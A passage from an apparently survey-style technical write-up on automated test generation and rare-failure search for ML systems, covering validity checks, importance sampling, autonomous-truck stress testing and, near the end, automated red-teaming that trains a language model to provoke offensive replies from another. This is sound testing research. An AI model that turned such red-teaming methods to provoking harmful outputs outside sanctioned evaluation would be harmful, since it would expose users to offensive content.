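| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
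| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not run |

Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of v. For house numbers, the estimate is about 61% for DeepXplore, 48% for DLFuzz, 8% for Sinvad and 5% for DeepJanus. DeepXplore has the highest estimate, although people accepted fewer of its images than of DLFuzz's or Sinvad's.

All these estimates are probably too high, because the study left out every image the two assessors disagreed on. That removed between 24% and 32% of the house numbers, depending on the tool, and half of Sinvad's 20 photographs.

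### Reconstruction error as a validity check

Paying two people to look at every image is expensive, and an autoencoder offers an automatic substitute. It copies images like those in its training data well and copies unfamiliar ones badly. The check encodes an image x, decodes the result and measures the difference:

error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. If the error exceeds a threshold, the image counts as invalid.

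Riccio and Tonella tried two checks of this kind. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on training images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of real images, here 0.01%, would fail. DAIV uses a related measure and also needs images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It picks the threshold that best separates these from images in the domain.

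The automatic checks accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in a few groups of images. Of 93 digits from DeepXplore, SelfOracle rejected 60 that people accepted and accepted 18 that people rejected, so it agreed with people on only 16%. DeepXplore had altered the backgrounds, which were black in every training image. SelfOracle also rejected all but one of DeepJanus's 76 house numbers, although people accepted 46 of them. With photographs, both checks accepted everything, including jumbled images from Sinvad that people rejected, because an autoencoder trained to copy varied photographs can copy almost any texture.

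The check therefore measures resemblance to the training data, which is only a rough guide to validity. It's likely to be lenient with a tool like Sinvad, whose generator learned from much the same data. Both checks accepted at least 97% of Sinvad's images on every task. The checks also provide no label, so all of Sinvad's house numbers passed.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The tools in the 2022 study differed in their search methods as well as their generators. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same genetic search on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided here by a text prompt that names the class. The researchers trained an existing diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, a little further on each dataset.

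The search was designed to reduce the classifier's confidence in the expected class relative to the closest competing class. It doubled the size of its changes after any round without progress. A total of 364 people judged the results. The table shows how many of 100 starting images led to a misclassified image that people found valid and that still showed the intended class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
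|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

These counts come from the larger of two initial step sizes. With smaller steps, the diffusion model's count for house numbers rose from 4 to 15, mainly because more of its images still showed the original digit. The VAE's counts on large photographs were low because its copies were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bears and 25 of the 100 pizzas before the search began.

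The diffusion model took almost two seconds to produce a small photograph, compared with two thousandths of a second for the GAN. The search produced 25 images per round, so a rough calculation from the published averages gives 26 minutes of computing for each useful small photograph with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN. But people had to look at about 14 failing images from the GAN to find each useful one, compared with 2.4 from the diffusion model. If the computer costs $0.50 an hour, the diffusion model is cheaper overall when judging an image costs more than about two cents.

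Training time depends on whether a suitable model already exists. The GAN for large photographs took 15 days to train, while adapting Stable Diffusion to the same task took half an hour.

### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

A tester can also raise v without changing the generator. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a standard adjustment for GANs called truncation:

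w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the latent vector, w̄ is the average vector, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.6, the vector moves 40% of the way to the average, and the image usually looks more typical of its class.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer. They made most of them by blending an image's vector with that of a rival class and searching for the smallest blend that did so. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, so they assessed validity and label in a single question.

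Without truncation, the search for handwritten digits used 504 starting vectors, and the two judges accepted 11 of the 25 images. With truncation at ψ = 0.6, the search used 455 starting vectors and the judges accepted 20 images, which halves the number of starting vectors needed per accepted test. The accepted images were also more alike, with an average visual difference of 0.152 instead of 0.194, so u may have fallen.

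An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each starting vector, and only as far as necessary. It produced 15 accepted digits from just 161 starting vectors, and these were more varied (0.252) than those made without truncation. On small colour photographs it hardly helped, taking 255 vectors instead of 275 to produce 13 accepted images.

A simpler method skips the blending and lowers ψ until the classifier's answer changes. On pictures of clothing, it produced 25 accepted images from 93 starting vectors, while blending without truncation produced 23 from 431.

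With only 25 images per setting, the smaller differences, such as the rise from 13 to 17 accepted colour photographs at ψ = 0.6, could easily be due to chance. The judges also knew which class each image was supposed to show, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

### Constraint layers for tables

Generators for tables have the opposite problem to generators for images, since the rules are available but the generator doesn't learn them. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, found that on one dataset, all five generators they tested broke the domain constraints in more than 95% of their samples. Their solution is a constraint layer, a repair step placed directly after the generator. It goes through the features in a fixed order. For each one, it works out the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the features it has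 already settled:

repaired value = min(max(value, lower bound), upper bound)

Suppose the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5. The layer derives in advance that x₁ must be greater than 5. If the generator produces (7, 3), the 7 stays and the 3 moves to just above 5, for example 5.1. If it produces (3, 3), both values become 5.1. Without the derived rule, the layer would leave x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ would then satisfy both rules.

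This guarantees that records satisfy the listed rules, but the first version handled only linear inequalities, such as the rule that a patient's lowest recorded haemoglobin can't exceed the highest. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, added rules joined by "or", under which the valid records can form separate regions. The rules must still be linear, so neither version can enforce the loan instalment formula. Gradients can pass through both layers, so a tester can include the layer while training the generator or add it afterwards, as *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains.

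In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024), Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues used the layer to generate failures. They trained four generators to take a real record and return a similar one that the model under test gets wrong. On a credit dataset, adding the layer to a trained generator raised the success rate against one network from 31% to 93%. Repairing records at the end had ruined earlier attacks on the botnet data, which has 360 rules. It probably did less damage here because these datasets have at most 31.

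Only one of the four generators did well, and on intensive-care records even its success rate was lower than the model's error rate on unaltered records. The genetic search MoEvA2 had the highest success rate in 9 of 12 pairings of dataset and network. After 1 to 25 minutes of training, however, the generator altered a whole set of records in under 0.2 seconds. That speed would make it a good first stage before a slower search.

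### Gaps in the generator's own data

A constraint layer removes impossible records but can't supply possible ones that the generator never learned to produce. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE learned from only a small sample of the domain and may represent the rest badly. The problem is worse when the generator is trained on the same data as the model under test, as the VAEs and GANs were in the comparison by Maryam and colleagues. Using the same data made the comparison fair, but it is a poor choice for finding a model's blind spots.

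If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on records that include no children, a generator trained on the same records is unlikely to generate a child's record, and a reconstruction check would probably reject one that a tester added by hand. Truncation worsens this by moving every test towards the typical patient. GANs can also miss part of the data they were trained on, because training sometimes settles on a few kinds of output that reliably fool the second network.

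Hand-built models don't have this weakness. The low-quality steering system in the DeepJanus experiment had learned from a single wavy road. DeepJanus found 56 valid roads that the system couldn't follow, because control points can describe bends that the training data never contained. A generator trained on pictures of that one road could have produced little else. Where no hand-built model exists, the tester can train the generator on broader data than the model under test had, or start from a general model such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's wider training may partly explain why it did so well on photographs.

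## Finding rare failures with few runs of the system

Even with a generator that has no gaps, the tester still has to run the system on each candidate. An image classifier takes milliseconds per candidate, but a simulated drive by an autonomous truck takes most of a minute, and a drive on a real road needs a vehicle and a safety driver. If the system is also reliable, nearly all of these runs end without incident, so p in the formula for the cost per useful test is close to zero.

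### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability r, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who has seen no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three. The statistician Hanley published it in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of successful operations as proof of safety.

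By this rule, 2,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. A fleet of trucks that performs the tested manoeuvre 10,000 times a day could still have up to 15 collisions a day. The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble ordinary use, so it doesn't cover conditions that the simulator leaves out.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs a failure rate below one in 100 million miles, and by the Rule of Three, it must drive 300 million miles without a failure to establish that. Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. With n random test runs and a failure rate of r, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nr), so estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to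 within 10% takes about 10 million runs.

It is also hard to choose between systems when none of them fails in testing. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. In 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no reason to prefer any one of the 36.

### Importance sampling

A tester can make failures more common by changing how often each situation occurs, and then correct for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

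r = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x)

The tester can therefore use importance sampling, which means drawing situations from Q, weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x), and dividing the total weight by the number of runs.

For example, suppose a large leftward sensor error occurs on one run in 1,000, and a truck crashes on 10% of those runs and on no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes the error occur on half of all runs, so each run with the error has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 50 end in a crash, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. With random testing, the chance of even one crash in 1,000 runs would be about one in ten.

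Now suppose a large rightward error is just as common and dangerous, so that the true rate is 2 in 10,000. If Q never produces rightward errors, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 and the mistake can't be detected from the data. If Q produces them on one run in 100,000, their weight is 0.001/0.00001 = 100. Nearly every batch of 1,000 runs still misses the rightward crashes and gives half the true rate. About one batch in 1,000 contains such a crash, and its estimate is 0.1, which is 500 times too high. The method is statistically unbiased because the average over all batches is correct, but hardly any single batch gives a usable estimate.

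*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a milder case from a driving simulator. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a distribution to the samples closest to failure, drew too few collisions from two outlying groups and too many from a rare group between them. A diffusion model more closely matched the true distribution of collisions. Up to 21.34% of its samples led to a collision, and its collision rate was higher than the cross-entropy method's in all but one scenario.

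The problem is harder for language models, because the weight of a whole text is the product of the weights of its words. If the sampling model's probability differs by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 words, the final weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a particular kind of rare output to a fixed prompt. They adjust the parameters of a copy of the model to make that output common, then sample from the copy. While adjusting it, they keep the copy closer to the original whenever a few samples start to account for most of the total weight.

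In the tests that were easiest to check, where the event was the appearance of a given token, this method used on average 800 times less computing than random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. That figure includes the computing used to adjust the copy. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models were small by current standards, because checking the estimates took a very large number of ordinary samples.

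The ideal Q contains only failures, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary use. Every weight then equals r, so a single run gives r exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing where the failures are, but a search may approximate it.

### Two searches on a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried two such searches on an autonomous truck's driving software. The researchers came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which helped fund the work. Earlier demonstrations had used simple driving models that crash often. In the researchers' own tests, one of these models, the Intelligent Driver Model, crashed in 40.1% of random runs, while the truck's commercial software did not crash in 2,000 random runs.

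In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while the truck misjudges that vehicle's position. At every time step, the simulator adds an error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of the error grows with distance:

- along the road: 0.02 × distance + 1
- across the road: 0.00625 × distance + 0.2

If the units are metres, a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a typical error of 2 metres along the road. The full sequence of errors in one run is a noise trajectory, which replaces x in the formulas above. The searches needed only black-box access to the driving software.

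Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as the worst that a specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor. They argue that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. This argument works better for the size of the errors than for their pattern over time. The search adds up log-probabilities step by step, as if successive errors were independent, but a misaligned sensor errs in the same direction for a whole drive. Such a steady error could be much more common in practice than the model implies.

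Adaptive stress testing, the first of the two searches, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the errors. The agent's reward has three parts:

- at each step, log P(a), the log-probability of the chosen error a
- at a collision, 0
- at the end of a run without a collision, −α − k·d, where d is the smallest distance between the truck and the other vehicle

The agent loses reward for unlikely errors, but also for failing to cause a crash. With the study's main settings, α = 5,000 and k = 1,000, a run in which the vehicles come no closer than 2 metres ends with a penalty of 7,000. The agent will therefore choose very improbable errors if they cause a collision. The researchers tried several values of α during tuning. At 10,000, 96% of runs ended in a collision and the average log-probability was −5,360. At 1,000, 72% ended in a collision and the average was −2,124. The method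 was also sensitive to the learning rate, and two of the four rates they tried produced collisions in only 3% of runs.

Diffusion-based failure sampling, the second search, trains a diffusion model to generate noise trajectories instead of pictures:

1. Draw 500 trajectories from the noise model and simulate them.
2. Record how close the truck came to the other vehicle in each run.
3. Keep the 30% of trajectories with the smallest distances.
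4. Train the diffusion model on these, giving it the distance as a second input.
5. Draw 500 new trajectories from the diffusion model and return to step 2.

Each round moves the model closer to collisions, and because it learns from many trajectories at once, it can represent several ways of crashing. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. Its samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than the samples from the other methods tested. On a toy problem, giving the model the distance as an input halved the number of rounds needed.

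The truck study trained each search on 1,000 runs and then tested it on 300 more.

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the errors | none found | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared speed of impact | none found | 165 | 115 |

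The costs assume a rented processor at $1.20 an hour and exclude training, which cost about $10.70 for stress testing and $15.50 for diffusion sampling. Including training raises the cost per collision in the test runs to about 6 cents for stress testing and $2.25 for diffusion sampling. Many of the training runs also ended in collisions, and counting those lowers the figures to 1.5 cents and 61 cents. Random testing cost about $31 and found no collisions.

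### Why the cheaper collisions may matter less

By any of these counts, stress testing is more than 20 times as efficient at finding collisions. But engineers have little reason to change the truck because of a collision caused by errors that no sensor will produce. Stress testing's errors were less likely by the study's measure, and its failures tended to follow a single pattern, which is known as mode collapse. Warner and colleagues found that the agent pushed the perceived position to the right before the crash, although only a leftward error was needed to cause it.

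The agent's errors also caused a collision in all 200 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or farther away. They take this as evidence that the failure pattern generalises, but the errors could also be so large that the truck would crash in almost any version of the scenario.

Warner and colleagues summarised the stress-testing collisions using principal component analysis, which describes many trajectories as mixtures of a few basic shapes. The collisions fell into three clusters. When the researchers turned each cluster back into a typical noise trajectory and replayed it, the truck crashed again in every scenario they tried. If the roughly 284 collisions amount to only three distinct failures, stress testing cost about $2.20 per distinct failure, excluding training. Diffusion sampling's nine collisions cost $0.52 each, so it would be cheaper per distinct failure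 if most of them were different. The researchers describe these collisions as more varied, but they applied the component analysis only to the stress-testing results, and nine collisions are too few to say much about variety.

The log-probabilities are also hard to compare, because each one is a sum over the steps of a run and the runs differ in length. Suppose ordinary errors score about −2 per step and extreme errors −10. A run of 1,000 steps with ordinary errors totals −2,000, while a run that crashes after 150 steps with extreme errors totals −1,500 and appears more likely. In the truck study, the sums for the two searches stop at the collision, but the sums for random runs cover the whole simulation. The researchers still conclude that diffusion sampling's failures are about as likely as random noise. That conclusion is too favourable, because a shortened run with the same total as a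 full one has less likely errors per step.

The comparison between the two searches is somewhat more reliable, since both sums stop at the collision. The errors from diffusion sampling were probably more likely, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing the length of each run. Comparing each run's total with the total for ordinary noise over the same steps would be fairer.

Some of the collisions may also not be the driving software's fault. Of the nine that diffusion sampling found, the researchers classed four as unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. They attributed the other five to the software. The classification may be lenient, since earlier braking might have prevented some of the four. The required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time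 to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. Diffusion sampling also produced ten near misses, which can point to the same weaknesses as collisions.

Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% measures how often the truck would crash in use. To estimate that, the tester would have to weight each collision by P(x)/Q(x), which the study does not do. The best available figure for the crash rate under this noise model is still the 0.15% bound from the random runs.

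### Learning from weaker versions

Both searches on the truck used the distance to the other vehicle to tell a near miss from a safe run. Many systems give no such signal, because a run only passes or fails. Uesato and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by using records from the system's training. An agent often falls or crashes while it is learning, and the situations in which it fails early on are often the ones in which it still fails, though less often, at the end of training.

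They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To look for a failure, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until the agent failed. Only the order of the predictions affects which situation is chosen, so predictions that are all ten times too high lead to the same choice.

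One way to estimate a failure rate is to use importance sampling, accepting each random starting situation with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A situation with a predicted chance of 4% is accepted 20% of the time, and one with 0.04% is accepted 2% of the time. The square root is the best choice when the same starting situation can end in either success or failure. It also keeps some runs for situations that look fairly safe.

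The table shows how many runs were needed in a driving game and in the humanoid simulation to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (driving) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate (driving) | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
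| Estimate the fall rate (humanoid) | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

With the predictor's training time included, finding a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate saved much less because it requires samples from every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure.

The method fails if the finished agent has weaknesses that its earlier versions lacked. Replaying only the situations that caused failures in training is riskier still. For one of the humanoid agents, none of those situations still caused a fall, but the agent could fall in others. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest using half the runs for the predictor and half for random testing. If the random half finds several failures, the tester uses the estimate from that half, and the whole test takes at most twice as many runs as random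 testing alone.

### Training only on the dangerous moments

Another way to learn more from each drive is to control the surrounding traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the vehicle under test. They started from records of ordinary driving so they could correct for the extra danger and estimate the accident rate without bias.

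Ordinary reinforcement learning does poorly at this because almost every moment of a drive is uneventful, which makes it hard to learn from the few moments that affect whether a crash occurs. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, so the networks that control the surrounding cars learn only from safety-critical data and the test vehicle meets more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

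Researchers tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated cars added around it. The tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than an evaluation in ordinary traffic. This kind of speedup depends heavily on how rare the failures are. Compared with random testing, a guided search that finds a failure in 100 runs reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10,000 if the system fails once in a million runs, but only by a factor of ten if it fails once in 1,000.

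### Cheap stand-ins for the real system

A tester may also have a system that is easier to run and fails in similar situations, such as a simulator of a robot. Failures in this proxy don't always occur in the target, the system the tester cares about. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the proxy only to adjust a prediction.

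They first train a network on a small number of target runs to predict how badly the target will do in a given scenario. For each candidate scenario, they then look at similar scenarios and calculate

estimate = average prediction + β × (proxy average over extra runs − proxy average over the same scenarios)

where β is larger when the proxy results and the predictions vary together. Suppose the average predicted risk in five similar scenarios is 0.40 and the proxy's average score in the same five is 0.50. Another 45 proxy runs nearby average 0.60, so the five scenarios were probably a little safer than is typical for the area. With β = 0.45, the estimate rises to 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.445. The method runs the target on scenarios with high estimates, and it favours scenarios unlike the ones already tested.

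In their largest driving test, the proxy replayed recorded drives, while in the target simulation the car's own decisions determined what happened next. Their method exposed a failure in 32% of 170 target runs, compared with 23% for random selection and 27% for the best competing method. Random selection would have needed about 240 runs to find as many failures. This improvement is well below the doubling that the researchers report as their best result, and failures were not rare in this test.

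If the correlation between the proxy and the predictions is ρ, the proxy can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². In the failure regions of the driving test, ρ was about 0.15, so the proxy could reduce the variance by only about 2%, and most of the improvement must have come from how the method spreads its runs. In a test of vehicle detection in photographs, with computer-generated copies as the proxy, ρ was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of runs that exposed a failure from 17% to 24%. Dropping the preference for unfamiliar scenarios raised the share to 30%, but the failures were more alike.

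The proxy also has to be fast. A robot-arm simulator that took 83 seconds per run allowed only 110 proxy runs, while a two-second simulation of a walking robot allowed 2,000.

### Dividing a fixed number of trials

A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester has to repeat each scenario. Repeating them all equally wastes trials on scenarios where the agent never fails. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) choose each trial based on the results so far and the harm a failure would do.

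The method gives every scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that the agent can't reverse, and keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before every trial, it draws one possible failure rate from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. This is called Thompson sampling. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, which sometimes produce draws high enough for those scenarios to be run again.

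Suppose a scenario with an impact of 5 has failed once in three trials. With a uniform starting distribution, its average estimated failure rate is 2/5, and multiplying that by its impact gives 2.0. A lookup with an impact of 1 that has failed in all three trials has an average estimated failure rate of 4/5, which gives 0.8. The method will therefore usually run the first scenario again. A fuller version also learns which features of a task, such as a payment, tend to go with failure, so it can produce reasonable estimates of the failure rates of scenarios it has not yet tried.

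Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this on 824 recorded trials of an agent that handled requests from simulated airline customers in 70 scenarios. The agent was built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With 50 trials, the fuller version found failures with a total impact of 215.4, which was 86.1% of the highest possible total and 3.5 times the 62.2 found by equal allocation. It found five times as much impact per dollar, counting only the cost of simulating the customers. With 700 trials, its advantage in total impact shrank to about 1.2 times, because by then both methods had used most of the recorded trials.

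Part of the 3.5-fold gain comes from the impact scores. Judging by the published cost figures, the method found roughly 44 failures in its 50 trials and equal allocation found about 22, so it found about twice as many. The total also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so a method that keeps returning to a scenario that fails will score well while finding few new problems. This suits a tester who wants to know how reliably an agent fails at an important task, but not one who wants to find many different failures.

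Equal allocation used about 34% of its 50 trials on scenarios that never failed in the records, while the adaptive method used 2.8%. The drawback is that the adaptive method barely tests some scenarios. After two trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a scenario's failure rate is still 78%.

### Searching outward from a seed

A tester who already has a test that the model passes can also save runs by choosing the order in which to try variations of it. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, start from a programming task in plain English and replace up to five of its words with words of similar meaning, which gives an average of 236 versions per task. They give these versions to the model one at a time, in order of distance from the original, nearest first. They stop when the model writes a program that behaves differently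 from the one it wrote for the original task.

If the list contains every variation up to that distance, the first failure is also the smallest change that makes the model fail. The search needed fewer than 17 queries per task on average, whichever of ten distance measures the researchers used. Trying all the versions would have taken about 14 times as many. The researchers compare their result with the 148 to 286 queries per failure reported for BASFuzz, another tool for testing language models, but that figure comes from a different study with different tasks.

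The search was short partly because the models typically failed after a change of two or three words. The four models in the study, Llama 2, Codex, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon, are several years old. A more robust model would pass more of the slightly changed versions, so the search would take longer.

Querying the model also took only a small part of the time. The model wrote each program in 18 seconds, but generating test data for the program and running it took more than five minutes, so 15 queries took nearly an hour and a half. Some of the failures may not be real. The word lists included "protagonist" as a substitute for "character" in a task about replacing characters in a text, and a model that writes a different program for the altered task may be correctly following the new wording.

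## Writing test cases with language models

Replacing words in an existing task produces tests that stay close to that task. A bank that is about to give its customers a chatbot also needs tests on subjects for which nobody has written a task yet, such as a customer who wants help hiding income. A language model can write thousands of these from a description of the domain, usually by some version of this procedure:

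1. People list the ways in which the model under test could fail. Such a list is a taxonomy.
2. Experts write a few seed cases for each entry.
3. A language model expands the seeds into many more cases.
4. A filter removes cases that are malformed, off the subject or repeated.
5. The model under test responds to the remaining cases.
6. A program, a person or another model scores the responses.

Impossible inputs are less of a problem here than with loan records, because a user can type almost anything. It is harder to know what a correct response is and to find kinds of failure beyond the obvious ones.

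### Templates filled in by software

Before language models wrote usable tests, software multiplied tests that people had written. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented a tool of this kind called CheckList. Its users fill in a grid whose rows are language abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test has a known answer, such as a plainly negative sentence.
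- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way at most. Adding an insult to a complaint, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare two outputs of the same model.

The user can produce many cases at once by writing a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap. Five negations, eight verbs and five things give 200 sentences, all with negative sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model misjudged 76.4% of the sentences in a test like this. Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences with negation in an ordinary test set.

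Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group of six worked unaided, another received the list of abilities, and the third received both the list and the template tool.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
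| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Multiplying the averages gives about 42 cases per person in the unaided group and about 2,700 in the group with templates. Yet most of the extra bugs came from the list of abilities, which took almost no effort to hand out. The templates added 0.7 bugs per person, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Cases from one template also tend to fail for the same reason, so u, the share of failures that are new, is low.

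The list helped experienced testers too. A Microsoft team used CheckList for about five hours on a sentiment model it was already selling and had tested extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### One model writing questions for another

Instead of using templates, Perez and colleagues had a language model continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and they kept any output that contained a question mark. This method drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 in all. They then tried three ways of raising that rate.

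In few-shot prompting, the generator's prompt includes five earlier questions as examples. The chance of choosing a question is proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply to it was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. In supervised learning, the generator trains for one pass on the questions that drew offensive replies. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of −log(1 − r), so raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the reward from 2.3 to 4.6. A penalty for drifting from the generator's original way of writing limits repetition.

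Few-shot prompting raised the failure rate without much change in variety. Supervised learning reached a similar rate with less variety, so the training added little benefit. The results of reinforcement learning depended on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.3, the generator wrote mostly "invisible" questions. With 0.4, its questions were about as varied and about as likely to succeed as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

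However, about 36% of the questions written by people were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those sampled from the language model without examples or training. The sampled questions are therefore better for testing what happens to a harmless user, while the people's questions are closer to what a hostile user would ask.

### People choosing from a model's suggestions

A language model writes tests quickly but often gets the expected answer wrong, whereas a person can quickly see whether a test makes sense. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) therefore introduces AdaTest, a tool in which a language model writes tests and a person checks them. AdaTest stores the tests in a tree of topics, so a folder on sensitive subjects might contain one folder on immigration and another on disability.

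In the testing loop, the tool shows a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) about seven tests from one topic, usually with the most successful ones last, where they influence the output most. The language model proposes 25 to 150 new tests. The tool runs them all on the model under test and sorts them by how close each came to a failure. The user looks only at the top few, accepts the valid ones and files them in the tree. The accepted tests serve as examples for the next round.

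Repeating this process can turn passing tests into failing ones. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model gave zero probability of being positive. Over several rounds, the probability for accepted suggestions rose to 0.28, then 0.6, and finally 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

In the debugging loop, the user trains the model on the failures and then runs the testing loop again, because a repair can cause new errors. One sentiment model learned not to label neutral statements about immigrants as negative, but the next round of tests showed that it had also begun to label strong opinions about immigration as neutral.

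Ten people with a background in machine learning used both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. AdaTest did worse than CheckList in only one of 80 combinations of user and task. They also found failures on topics where CheckList's published tests had shown failure rates of 0% to 4% for the same sentiment model.

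Another 24 people with no technical background tested a model that flags toxic comments and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves. They always worked unaided first, so some of this gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice explains a factor of at most 2.5, which would leave a fourfold improvement.

The testers' backgrounds also mattered. Half were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote acceptable political comments for both sides. When other people from each side checked the comments written for their side, they accepted those by outsiders only half as often as those by people on their own side. A tester from outside the group that will use a model can easily misjudge what people in that group would say.

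### From a description of a behaviour to scored conversations

More capable language models can take over the user's part as well. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, needs only a description of a behaviour and some settings. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
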